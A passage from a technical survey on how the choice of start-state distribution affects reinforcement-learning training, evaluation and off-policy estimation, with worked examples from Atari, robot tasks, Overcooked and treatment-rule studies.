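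*Dual-Based Weight Selection for Approximate Linear Programming* (Li, Cire and colleagues, 2026) makes the repetition converge. Every linear program has a companion, its dual, whose solution here assigns a number to each pair of state and action. These numbers partly reflect how often a policy would take each action in each state. The method turns them into a policy that chooses at random, favouring actions with larger numbers, and moves the weights towards how often that policy visits each state from the deployment starts. This policy changes smoothly with the weights, and enough smoothing guarantees convergence to a single set of weights, whatever the initial weights. The drawback is that the final weights match the visits of the randomised policy, while the analyst uses a policy that always picks the action that looks best. The paper's bound on the loss includes a term for the disagreement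 between the two policies.

In one test, Li and colleagues controlled a queue with up to 49,999 jobs using an estimate with only four coefficients. One fixed weighting concentrated on short queues, averaging 9 jobs, and another on longer queues, averaging about 1,000. The table shows the discounted costs.

| Deployment start | Best possible | Weights on short queues | Weights on long queues | Dual-based weights |
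|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually a short queue | 391 | 394 | 517 | 395 |
| Empty queue | 117 | 117 | 229 | 119 |
| Nearly full queue | 2,496,722 | 2,497,281 | 2,496,725 | 2,496,725 |

Putting the weight on long queues nearly doubled the cost when the queue started empty. Putting it on short queues added only 0.02 per cent when the queue started nearly full, because clearing the backlog accounts for most of the cost under any policy. The dual-based weights came close to the best possible cost in all three cases, but the method required the deployment start distribution each time.

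Weighting states by the deployment start distribution can perform very badly. In a hospital scheduling problem, for a clinic with 60 scans a day, it led to a cost of 568,113, about 53 times the 10,788 achieved with dual-based weights. For a smaller clinic with 10 appointments a day, the start distribution worked as well as the dual-based weights, while the older repetition method cycled between two poor policies at more than 22 times the cost.

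Li and colleagues also tried a much simpler choice, weighting states by how often a policy that acts at random visits them. It did equally well in both clinics and took about 10 seconds to compute, compared with 156 for the dual-based method. In these examples, most of the gain came from covering the states that runs reach later, and matching the final policy's visits added little. The dual-based weights did clearly better when the estimate was flexible enough to use them. In a very small version of the problem, the two sets of weights gave the same cost when the estimate had 5 coefficients, but the dual-based weights gave a 9 per cent lower cost when it had 70.

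### When good restarts are not enough

The guarantee for conservative policy iteration assumes that step 2 finds a policy close to the best possible improvement. A limited class of policies may not contain one. The goal must then be to come close to the best policy *in the class*, whether or not that policy is optimal, which is called **agnostic learning**. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where choosing the predictor with the fewest errors on a large enough random sample achieves the corresponding goal for any class of limited complexity.

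Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that good restarts are not always enough to find a near-best policy in a practical number of runs. In the problems they construct, no policy in the class visits any state more than 6 times as often as the restart distribution draws it. Any deterministic algorithm that must return a policy from the class still needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with run length to come within 1/16 of the best one.

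Their construction resembles a combination lock. A secret sequence of actions keeps the agent in "good" states and earns a reward of 1 at the end, while a wrong action leads to "bad" states, where the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The policies in the class are fixed sequences of actions. Each hidden state appears to the agent as one of exponentially many observations, so the agent almost never sees the same observation twice and can't tell when it has left the good states.

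The restart distribution also covers "distractor" states that the agent can't reach from the real start. They work like the good states, except that the rewards for the last action are swapped. After the first step, a restart lands in a good state with probability 1/4, a distractor with probability 1/4 and a bad state with probability 1/2. The secret sequence then earns

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

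on average. With the last action changed, the good states and the distractors trade places and the average is again 1/2. Every other sequence ends in a bad state and also earns 1/2. The restarts therefore reveal nothing about which sequence is best, and the agent has to try combinations from the real start.

The construction depends on the class being too limited, because a fixed sequence can't end differently in distractors and in good states, as an optimal policy would. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether the same barrier exists when the class contains an optimal policy, but they show that conservative policy iteration can fail even then. Its guarantee requires a stronger condition, **policy completeness**, which means that for every policy in the class, the class also contains one that takes the best action at a given step, assuming the original policy takes over afterwards.

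Knowing only that a good restart distribution exists helps even less. In another construction, some distribution has a ratio of just 2 and the class is complete, but the agent has to find that distribution itself. It still needs exponentially many samples, even if it can test any action in any state it chooses.

The result changes if the algorithm can also return to any state it has already seen, because it can then replay the same observation many times to work out which hidden state lies behind it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that combines such returns with good restarts and needs only polynomially many samples. It applies to problems with a small number of hidden states, each with its own set of observations. It also requires a stricter form of coverage, in which the restart distribution covers every possible single transition well. None of these results covers how to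 choose restarts for a particular robot.

### Long-run averages forget the start

μ controls the visitation ratio only through the guaranteed share of discounted time in each restart state, (1 − γ)μ(s). This share shrinks as γ approaches 1. When half of the pump's restarts are in the "on" state, the guaranteed share there is 5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 0.05 per cent at γ = 0.999.

Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) explain in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* that, under the average-reward objective, the stationary distribution does not depend on where the run began, so no choice of μ can keep a policy's visits to a state above a chosen level. If a policy runs a pump with probability 0.01 each minute, the pump is on 1 per cent of the time in the long run, wherever it starts. The best policy keeps the pump on all the time, so it spends 100 times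 as long in the "on" state. Restarting the pump more often would raise that 1 per cent, but the long-run average would then describe a different process.

Arda and Eryilmaz assume instead that every policy keeps returning to every state. This keeps the ratio finite, though possibly very large. They study a method that updates the policy in every state with growing step sizes, and prove that the loss remaining after k rounds is at most a constant times (1 − 1/χ)ᵏ, where χ is an upper limit on the ratio during training. At χ = 100, this bound takes about 229 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Errors in the estimated action values can leave a permanent loss, and χ multiplies part of it.

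The ratio can fall during training, however, because it compares the best policy's visits with the current policy's, which become more alike as the policy improves. Arda and Eryilmaz prove that the eventual speed of training depends on the ratio late in training, not on its worst value. In their experiments, training reached this faster rate after a brief warm-up.

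## Experiments that start trained agents from other states

A bound on the loss from a wrong weighting can be far above the actual loss, as it is for policy Q. To measure the actual loss, researchers train an agent, stop its learning and start it from states drawn from a distribution ρ that they choose. The average return estimates J_ρ(π). In the grid experiment described earlier, the agents instead kept learning after their starting positions moved.

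### Harder starts and poor generalisation

A policy's score can fall because it chooses badly from the new starting states, or because even the best policy earns less from them. Researchers also call a policy's loss relative to π*, the best policy from every state, its **regret**. The fall in score then splits into two parts:

J_μ(π) − J_ρ(π) = [J_μ(π*) − J_ρ(π*)] + [regret_ρ(π) − regret_μ(π)].

The first bracket is how much harder the new starts are. The second is how much further the policy falls short of the best policy from those starts, and only this part can be due to poor generalisation.

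For the delivery robot, the best policy, R, scores 1.5 points lower in use than in the tests, so the deployment starts are 1.5 points harder. P's score falls by 4.0 points, so the other 2.5 points come from extra regret. Q is closer to the best policy in use than in the tests, with its regret shrinking from 1.8 to 0.8, but its score still falls by 0.5 points because the starts are harder. An engineer who saw only the fall in Q's score might wrongly conclude that Q generalises badly.

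In a video game or a robot simulator, nobody knows the optimal policy π*. Researchers can train a second agent from the new starts and use its score as a reference, but few of the experiments below do this. Without a reference, a test can still rank agents fairly if they all face the same new starts, because the starts are equally hard for all.

### Atari games from no-op and human starts

Some of the earliest tests used Atari 2600 games. The emulator that runs these games is deterministic, so each game begins in the same state and the same sequence of actions always has the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising one good sequence. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that does this. It repeats the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random action. In an earlier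 comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents from two kinds of starting state:

- With **no-op starts**, the game runs for a random number of frames with the "do nothing" action before the agent takes control.
- With **human starts**, the agent takes over at one of 100 points sampled from a professional player's games, and only the points it then scores count.

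Nair and colleagues compared DQN with Gorila, a version of DQN that collects experience from 100 copies of the game at once. Gorila scored higher than DQN on 31 of 49 games from no-op starts and on 41 from human starts. They suggest that Gorila generalised better because the parallel copies exposed it to many more states.

In Gopher, DQN averaged 8,520 points from no-op starts and 2,732 from human starts, while Gorila averaged 5,279 and 4,373, so their ranking reversed. The human starts don't seem to have been much harder, since the professional scored 2,321 and 2,311, and an agent that pressed random buttons scored 258 and 250. The agents also had a longer time limit from human starts, 30 minutes instead of 5, although it included the time the human had already played. Most of DQN's drop in this game therefore looks like poor generalisation. In seven of the 49 games, DQN scored below the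 random agent from human starts, which never happened from no-op starts.

In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) used both kinds of start to compare DQN with several improved versions, including the Rainbow agent, which combines six improvements. They scaled each game's score so that a random agent gets 0 per cent and a human expert gets 100 per cent. The table shows the median over 57 games.

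| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Dueling DDQN | 151% | 117% |
| Prioritized DDQN | 140% | 128% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| DDQN | 117% | 110% |
| DQN | 79% | 68% |

Rainbow ranked first and DQN last from both no-op and human starts, but the order in between changed. Prioritized DDQN was fourth from no-op starts and second from human starts. Some of the differences in score are small, and the scores come from several research groups' implementations, so the exact order in the middle is uncertain.

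Hessel and colleagues also used no-op starts in training, so the left column estimates performance under μ. They interpret the difference between the columns as a sign of how much an agent has overfitted to its own trajectories. That interpretation assumes the rescaling removes any difference in difficulty. The median could also fall if human starts leave a strong agent less room to outscore the expert.

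Machado and colleagues raise this kind of objection to human starts. An agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but it can't from a late starting point, because part of the game is over. DQN scored 16.2 in Pong from human starts and 18.9 from no-op starts, so the difference may not reflect any loss of skill. They also note that it is hard to choose starting states that are meaningful and free of researcher bias. The 100 human starts per game came from one professional's play, so they reflect the situations this player tended to reach.

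No-op starts have the opposite weakness. They may change very little, and in Freeway they have no effect. Under either method, the game is still deterministic after the start, so a program that practised from each start could memorise a separate sequence for each.

Machado and colleagues recommend **sticky actions** instead, in which the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at every step. This reduced the Brute's score in the game Asterix from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Sticky actions work well for exposing memorised sequences, but they don't change the starting state, so an agent that copes with them could still fail when it takes over from a human halfway through a game.

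These results are now mainly of historical interest. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that researchers increasingly consider the Atari benchmark saturated. But most implementations still default to the no-op start, a random wait of up to 30 no-ops, so anyone who uses those defaults also adopts this start distribution.

### Altered boards in Amidar

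Amidar is one of the games in which DQN did much worse from human starts, scoring 133 points instead of 740. The player moves along a grid of lines, earns points for each line segment on first crossing it, and has to avoid five enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copy of the game in which they could change any part of the starting state. They divided the possible states into three groups:

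- **On-policy states** are those that the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- **Off-policy states** are those that it could reach by acting differently.
- **Unreachable states** are valid positions that it could never reach from the normal start.

Witty and colleagues created off-policy states by letting the agent take over from a human or another trained agent after 100 to 900 steps, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. An agent may have visited such states during training without the evaluator knowing. It cannot have visited unreachable states, which they created by changing the board before play began. They removed or shifted enemies, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or put the player in a random place.

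The agent, an improved version of DQN, often failed after small changes. In one example, marking a single segment as crossed cut its reward by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it closer to finishing the level. Marked segments and random player positions caused the largest losses. In these games the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without crossing any segment.

Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each type of altered board to find out whether those boards were simply harder. The table shows how much each of these reference agents earned on its own type of board, as a share of what the original agent earned on the normal board.

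| Change to the starting state | Reference agent's reward |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player in a random position | 90% |
| Up to four segments already crossed | 77% |
| One enemy shifted along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

An agent can thus earn at least 90 per cent of the usual reward from random positions, so harder starts explain little of the original agent's collapse there. In the last row, the reference agent earned only 14 per cent on a board with fewer enemies, which should be easier, so its training probably failed. The method's weakness is that a reference agent's score gives only a lower bound on the achievable reward.

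Witty and colleagues also used a measure that needs no reference agent. DQN predicts its future reward in each state, and they subtracted the reward it earned from this prediction. An agent in a hopeless position can correctly predict that it will earn nothing, so difficulty alone doesn't cause an error. On the normal board the errors were small and centred on zero, but in off-policy and unreachable states the agent consistently predicted more reward than it earned. This measure can miss a policy that acts badly but accurately predicts its low reward, so it can only supplement the reference agents.

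### Training from a handful of starting states

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 1 and 100 random seeds, each of which fixed one starting state, and tested them on 100 other seeds. Both sets came from the same distribution, so the tests measured how well training on a small sample of starting states prepared an agent for others from that distribution.

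In simple tasks, agents generalised well after training on only a few seeds. About 10 were enough for swinging up a two-link pendulum, and 5 for a robot arm throwing a ball into a box. When Zhang and colleagues added four more boxes and told the agent which one to hit, it still did worse on new starts than on its training starts, even after training on 100 seeds. With only one training seed in this harder task, its test score improved slightly and then dropped as the agent overfitted to its single start.

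Overfitting also depended on the form of the observations. Agents that balanced a pole on a cart showed no overfitting when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clear overfitting when they received images. In another task, the agent uncovered a picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and had to name the digit. A gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training pictures.

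Zhang and colleagues then widened the range of starting states for the throwing task by multiplying the initial state by up to 100. The table shows average returns on the test seeds, where values closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | Normal range | 20 times wider | 100 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
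| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Training on 5 seeds instead of 1 raised the return by about 48 points, while testing on the widest range lowered it by between 9 and 17. The number of training starts therefore mattered more than the width of the test range. But the agents trained on 1 seed and on 100 both lost about 9 points at the widest range. Extreme starts may be harder for any policy, or sampling more starts from the normal range may not prepare an agent for them. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on the wide range, which could have helped to settle this.

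### Walkers that cannot get up

Standard tests of simulated walking robots start the robot upright and close to its normal stride. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) found that policies trained this way work only in the narrow set of states they tend to visit. A small push made the two-legged walker fall, and it couldn't get up. A simulated swimmer couldn't correct its course after the researchers turned it.

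They then trained policies from more varied states. In some runs the walker began lying on the ground, and the swimmer began facing a random direction. They then started all agents from the same position, disturbed them, and measured how far each one travelled. They pushed the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second, and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees. The policies trained from varied starts did best, even though nobody had pushed them during training.

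The varied starts may not explain all of the improvement. The standard walker and hopper tasks end a run when the robot falls, so it can't learn to get up. To check the effect of this rule, the researchers also trained agents from narrow starts without it. The redesigned tasks, however, differed in their physical parameters and rewards, including extra reward for standing at the right height, so the study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the starting states.

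### Two ways to score a robot that nobody resets

A training method can rank first or last depending on whether researchers score the policy it produces or the rewards it earns while learning. Sharma and colleagues showed this in 2021 with EARL, a benchmark that defines both kinds of score for six simulated robot tasks in which the environment resets only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps.

**Deployed policy evaluation** repeatedly takes the learner's current policy π_t during training and tests it from the deployment start distribution. In theory, it adds up the regret of these policies,

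D = Σ_t [J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π_t)],

so a method does well if it finds a good policy early. In practice, the researchers ran ten test episodes every 10,000 training steps and also reported the final policy's return.

**Continuing policy evaluation** has no separate test. It measures the average reward per step over the learner's whole lifetime,

C = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) E[Σ_{t≤h} r(s_t, a_t)],

where the actions a_t are those that the learner takes while training, including exploratory ones. The first scheme suits a robot that learns in a laboratory and then goes to work. The second suits a robot that learns on the job, such as one that keeps a home clean.

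In the Tabletop-Organization task, a gripper has to move a mug to one of four places and earns a reward of 1 for each step that the mug is there. The table compares five training methods, with standard errors over five runs in brackets. The deployed column shows the final policy's score, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Deployed | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Naive RL: a standard algorithm with rare resets | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.012 (0.004) |
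| FBRL: also learns to undo the task | 0.94 (0.04) | 0.005 (0.001) |
| R3L: also learns to seek unfamiliar states | 0.96 (0.04) | 0.001 (0.000) |
| VaPRL: practises from a planned sequence of starts | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.009 (0.000) |
| Oracle RL: a standard algorithm with frequent resets | 0.80 (0.11) | – |

Naive RL had the worst final policy but the highest lifetime reward. Once the mug is in place, a naive learner can keep it there and collect reward at every step. The other methods make the agent move the mug away and practise again, which lowers its reward during training but produces a better policy.

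The difference in lifetime reward between naive RL and VaPRL is less than one standard error, so their order could be chance. The reversal between naive RL and R3L is clearer, because R3L had one of the best final policies but less than a tenth of naive RL's lifetime reward. The two schemes also disagreed when a robot arm learned to close a door. Naive RL had a lifetime reward of 0.373 per step, but its final policy never succeeded in the deployed test. FBRL had a lower lifetime reward, 0.329, and its final policy always succeeded. A method can also do well under both schemes. In a task where a four-legged robot walked to different places in a pen, R3L scored higher under both than the other methods that trained with rare resets.

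Sharma and colleagues also tested three of the final tabletop policies from starting states spread uniformly over the state space. Oracle RL's policy lost 37.4 per cent of its performance, FBRL's lost 14.3 per cent and VaPRL's lost 2 per cent. VaPRL's policy did nearly as well from the uniform starts as from the usual ones, so the uniform starts can't be much harder, and most of oracle RL's loss must come from poor generalisation.

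Frequent resets are a plausible cause. They kept the oracle learner close to the usual starts and the goal, while learners with rare resets drifted into the corners of the table and had to find their way back. But the methods also differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only one task.

### Tests of changed starts since 2025

Recent work on robustness often changes what the agent sees, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that passing such tests doesn't show that an agent is robust to new starting states. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) therefore changed the starting state. They used Overcooked, a game in which one agent controls two cooks who make and deliver onion soup. Before play began, they added up to three items, such as an onion on an empty counter, always leaving the kitchen in a state that ordinary play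 could have produced.

Their study compares agents trained only from the standard kitchen with agents trained from a mixture of standard and altered kitchens. The second group serves as a reference that many earlier studies lacked. The table shows average scores in three kitchen layouts, with and without randomly placed items.

| Layout | Standard training, no items | Standard training, random items | Varied training, no items | Varied training, random items |
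|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 88.4 | 311.7 | 240.2 |
| Cross | 399.5 | 36.1 | 391.7 | 173.3 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 46.9 | 330.9 | 172.8 |

In Coordination Ring, the items lowered the standard agents' score by 253 points and the score of the agents with varied training by 72. If the second figure measures how much harder the altered kitchens are, harder starts explain about 28 per cent of the standard agents' drop and poor generalisation explains the rest. By the same calculation, harder starts explain about 60 per cent of the drop in Cross and 58 per cent in Matrix.

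These shares depend on how good the reference agents are. The agents with varied training practised on only a few altered kitchens and may themselves have generalised badly to the others. In Cross, the study's best agents, which had extra training against altered kitchens, lost only 127 points with random items. Using them as the reference lowers the share due to harder starts from 60 to 35 per cent. Wang and Liu also observe that the items rarely got in the cooks' way, so the agents could often have carried on as before.

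They then placed the items where they expected the most disruption to a particular agent's choices. The standard agents' average score fell to 36.8 in Coordination Ring and 5.0 in Cross. These scores show how badly an agent can do from starts chosen to disrupt it, but they don't predict its average in a kitchen where people leave items at random.

Other recent tests differ mainly in how they choose the new starts. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) defines robustness as performance from a separate start distribution that is broader than the task's own. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions such as "pick up a key". The researchers ran a pretrained policy 100 times in each world to find which rooms it could reach. They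 then placed the fine-tuned agent at 10 random positions in each of those rooms and recorded how often it succeeded at the first attempt. This method gives every room equal weight, even if runs rarely pass through it, and leaves out rooms that the pretrained policy never found.

A benchmark in *CARE* (2026) instead bases the weights on observed failures. It tests whether robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions can recover when something goes wrong. The researchers ran policies without a recovery method and recorded how far the robot deviated from its task, and at what stage. They then sampled deviations from this record, introduced each one at the corresponding stage of a normal run, and let the simulated physics play out. They started every method from the same set of resulting states.

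This avoids some of the researcher bias that Machado and colleagues found in hand-picked starts, because common failures automatically get more weight than rare ones. The weights still depend on which policies the researchers observed, so a new policy that fails in different places would need a new record.

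## Estimating deployment performance and choosing between policies

The most direct way to measure J_ρ is to run the agent from its deployment starts, but engineers often have only test results from μ or a log of an older policy. If they know roughly where the agent will start in use, they can estimate J_ρ from these data. The estimate may be much less precise than you would expect from the number of runs.

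### Reweighting test results

Sort the test episodes by type of starting state and average the returns in each group. If group g averaged v̂_g in the tests and makes up a share ρ_g of deployment starts, the estimate is

Ĵ_ρ = Σ_g ρ_g v̂_g.

This is the same as weighting each episode by ρ_g/μ_g, where μ_g is the group's share of the tests. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same formula, with failure rates in place of returns, to estimate how often a model will fail in operation. The formula assumes that the test starts in each group resemble the deployment starts in that group. If every street test begins at the north end and customers switch the robot on at the south end, no choice of group weights will correct the street average.

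Large weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 test episodes start with a low battery, but half of all deployment runs do. Each of the 50 low-battery episodes then has a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each of the other 950 has a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526. The **effective sample size** is

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (50 × 10² + 950 × 0.526²) ≈ 190.

If returns vary equally in both groups, the estimate is only as precise as one from 190 episodes drawn from ρ, because half of its weight comes from just 50 episodes. If returns vary more when the battery is low, it is even less precise.

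When the test draws its starts at random, the number of low-battery episodes also varies, typically by about 7 either way. With 57 of them, the weights add up to 1,066 instead of 1,000, and a policy that earns exactly 10 points in every episode gets an estimate of 10.7. Averaging within each group first, or dividing by the sum of the weights, avoids this error.

### Stratified testing

Engineers who control the starting state can avoid most of this loss through **stratified testing**, which means fixing the number of episodes in each group. With 500 low-battery episodes and 500 others, the effective sample size is the full 1,000. Running only 95 of each would match the precision of the original 1,000 episodes.

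Stratification matters most when only a few trials are possible. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests of robot arms are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials. If 5 per cent of starts have a low battery, 50 random trials have an 8 per cent chance of including no low-battery starts. Even with two equally common conditions, 100 random trials might split 55 to 45, whereas stratification gives exactly 50 of each.

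Matching the test shares to ρ is a good default, but it isn't always the most efficient choice. Suppose that 1 per cent of deployment runs start in a dangerous state, that the policy fails in 20 per cent of those runs, and that it never fails in the others. The overall failure rate is 0.2 per cent. A thousand tests drawn from ρ would show about two failures and estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Starting half of the tests in the dangerous state and reweighting the results to match ρ cuts the standard error to about 0.018 points. In general, the best number of tests for a group is proportional to its deployment share times the standard deviation of its returns.

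*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) tests agents on deliberately chosen states and reweights the results in this way. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to walking robots and robot arms. They train a model to predict which situations lead to failure, select those situations more often, and weight each one by P(s)/q(s), where P is the target distribution and q is the sampling distribution. For recorded demonstrations, they mix a share ε of the target distribution into q, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. This correction needs only the probability of choosing each situation, so it also works for robot policies whose action probabilities are hard to compute.

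Comparing two models requires a confidence interval only for their weighted difference. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports that sampling test items in proportion to the target weights, instead of uniformly, reduced the median number needed from 33,085 to 25,485. In another comparison, requiring a separate confidence statement for each of 57 groups added far more tests than a better allocation among the groups could save. It therefore makes sense to sample by group but draw the main conclusion from the weighted total.

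### States that nobody tested

If 5 per cent of deployment runs start in an alley that no test used, there is no alley episode to give weight to. Scaling up the other groups to fill the gap amounts to assuming that the alley is like the average of the others. A more honest estimate is a range. Policy P scores 5.2 on the deployment starts that the tests covered. If a run can't earn more than 12 points and the engineers stop it at −20, P's overall score lies between

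0.95 × 5.2 + 0.05 × (−20) = 3.94  
0.95 × 5.2 + 0.05 × 12 = 5.54.

More tests from the depot and the street can't narrow this range below 1.6 points. But if returns in the alley have a standard deviation of 4, 20 tests there would reduce the uncertainty from the alley to about ±0.09 points.

If nobody can test the new states, the remaining option is to keep the agent out of them. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on medical treatment rules, recommends limiting deployment to patients like those for whom a trial gave strong evidence. This recommendation applies when treatment effects have changed along with the patient population and retraining isn't feasible.

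### Correcting a log for both starts and actions

**Off-policy evaluation** estimates a policy's value from another policy's data. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) defines the goal of this method as the average of v_π over a chosen state distribution, so the analyst still has to choose a weighting. Test results need reweighting only for their starting states, because the policy under study chose the actions. A log from an older policy b also needs a correction for the actions, so each run's weight is ρ/μ at its starting state multiplied by π/b for each action taken.

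Suppose that the log holds 1,000 runs of the delivery robot, 950 from the depot and 50 from the side street, and that half of all deployment runs will start in the street. The old controller always took the main road from the depot. From the street, it took the back roads 20 per cent of the time and otherwise drove back to the depot first. The engineers want to evaluate policy R, which always takes the back roads from the street. With the values used throughout, the possible estimates are:

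| Correction | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old controller from the log's starts | 9.65 |
| Actions only | R from the log's starts | 9.85 |
| Starts only | Old controller from the deployment starts | 6.5 |
| Both | R from the deployment starts | 8.5 |

Only the last row gives the estimate the engineers need. But the two corrections multiply, so each of the 10 street runs that took the back roads has a weight of 10 × 5 = 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 40.

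### Evaluating a policy for a different population

Many applications involve a single decision per person, such as which advertisement to show. A company may have results from one region and want to predict how a new policy would do in another, where it knows only the customers' characteristics. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, studied this case. Let x stand for a person's characteristics, y for the outcome and f̂(x, a) for a model's prediction of the outcome after action a. With r(x) = ρ(x)/μ(x) and w(a, x) = π(a|x)/b(a|x), their estimator is

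average over the log of r(x) w(a, x) [y − f̂(x, a)]  
+ average over the new population of Σ_a π(a|x) f̂(x, a).

The second line predicts the average outcome in the new population, and the first line corrects that prediction using the model's errors in the log. The estimator is **doubly robust**. With enough data, it converges to the true average if either the prediction model or the product of the two ratios is correct. If the model is correct, its errors average zero under any weights, and if the product is correct, the first line cancels the model's bias.

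In an ordinary randomised trial, the experimenters know the action probabilities, so the usual doubly robust estimator converges to the right value even if the prediction model is wrong. Kato and colleagues show that this protection disappears when the population changes, because the analyst must still estimate the population ratio r(x). Without that ratio, the usual estimator converges to the right value only if the prediction model is correct. They also derive a lower limit on the large-sample error of such estimators. Part of this limit is proportional to the average of r²w² times the variance of the outcome, so the limit is especially high when the population and action ratios are large together. Knowing the old policy and the old population exactly does not lower it.

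In the experiments, the doubly robust estimator was more reliable than the alternatives but not always the best. On a vehicle dataset logged by a random policy, its mean squared error was 0.037, compared with about 0.21 for prediction alone and 0.233 for the better of two weighting methods. On satellite images, also logged by a random policy, the same weighting method did better, with an error of 0.022 compared with 0.154 for the doubly robust estimator.

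Later work extends this to choosing a policy for the new population. *Optimal Policy Adaptation under Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that when the target data contain no treatments or outcomes, one must assume that the old data record everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, that the two populations overlap, and that people with the same characteristics respond alike in both. The last assumption is the requirement that only the starting states have shifted. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) found in a simulation that its outcome-prediction method outperformed weighting-based ones by more as the populations grew further apart. However, it measured the methods against slightly different target quantities.

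In *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Wang, Wentzlof and colleagues (2025) applied both corrections to data on patients with sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. They learned a rule for when to use mechanical ventilation from one hospital's records and adapted it to intensive care units across the United States. The populations differed considerably, with about 33 per cent of patients readmitted in the hospital's records and about 5 per cent in the national units. The rule learned with population weights had an estimated survival rate of 76.2 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent for the rule learned without them.

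The second set of records had no survival data, so Wang and colleagues could not confirm the gain. The comparison is also meaningful only if both estimates weight patients to match the new population. In a simulation where they knew the better treatment for each patient, the unweighted rule chose it for 86.0 per cent of the target patients and the weighted rule for 93.6 per cent. The best possible rule of the same linear form achieved 94.5 per cent. No linear rule could choose correctly for every patient, so the weighting determined which patients the rule treated correctly.

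### Where the start distribution enters DICE

For a long run, the product of action ratios becomes too variable to use. The DICE family of methods (short for "distribution correction estimation") instead estimates how often the new policy would visit each state and action, compared with how often they appear in the log:

ζ(s, a) = d_π(s, a)/d_D(s, a).

Here d_π is the discounted visitation distribution of π when it starts from ρ, and d_D is the distribution of the logged data. The average of ζ times the reward across the logged data equals (1 − γ)J_ρ(π).

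The pump from the earlier examples shows how ζ depends on the starts. Suppose the log records someone running the pump, with the pump off beforehand in half of the entries and already on in the other half. For "always run" at γ = 0.9 from a cold start, ζ is 0.2 for the entries where the pump was off and 1.8 for those where it was on. The weighted average reward is 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.75) + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.15, and dividing by 1 − γ gives a value of 1.5. From a warm start, ζ is instead 0 and 2 for these entries, and the same log gives a value of 2.5.

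The difficulty is finding ζ without observing d_π. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, do so by choosing a function ν(s, a) that minimises

½ E_D[x(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) E_ρ[ν(s₀, a₀)], where x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)].

The second expectation draws s₀ from ρ and a₀ from π. If we take the discounted sum of x along a run of π, the later values of ν cancel, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, leaving only the value at the start. The second term therefore equals the average of x over π's visits. Minimising ½d_D x² − d_π x for each state and action gives x = d_π/d_D, which is ζ.

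The start distribution appears only in the second term, so to evaluate a policy for deployment, an analyst needs a sample of deployment starting states for that term but no outcomes from deployment. The logged data can start from any states, as long as it covers every state and action that the policy would reach from ρ.

*Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) shows that several DICE methods solve versions of one optimisation problem, which produces both ζ and the action values q_π. The analyst can then average ζ times the reward over the log, or average q_π over the starting states. Only ζ depends on ρ, so an analyst comparing many possible start distributions could fit q_π once and average it over each, but would have to refit ζ every time. Yang and colleagues found that estimates from ζ were generally better in practice, and that the term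 added to stabilise the fitting of ζ biases the fitted action values. *Average-DICE* (2025) estimates the ratio of state distributions by regression.

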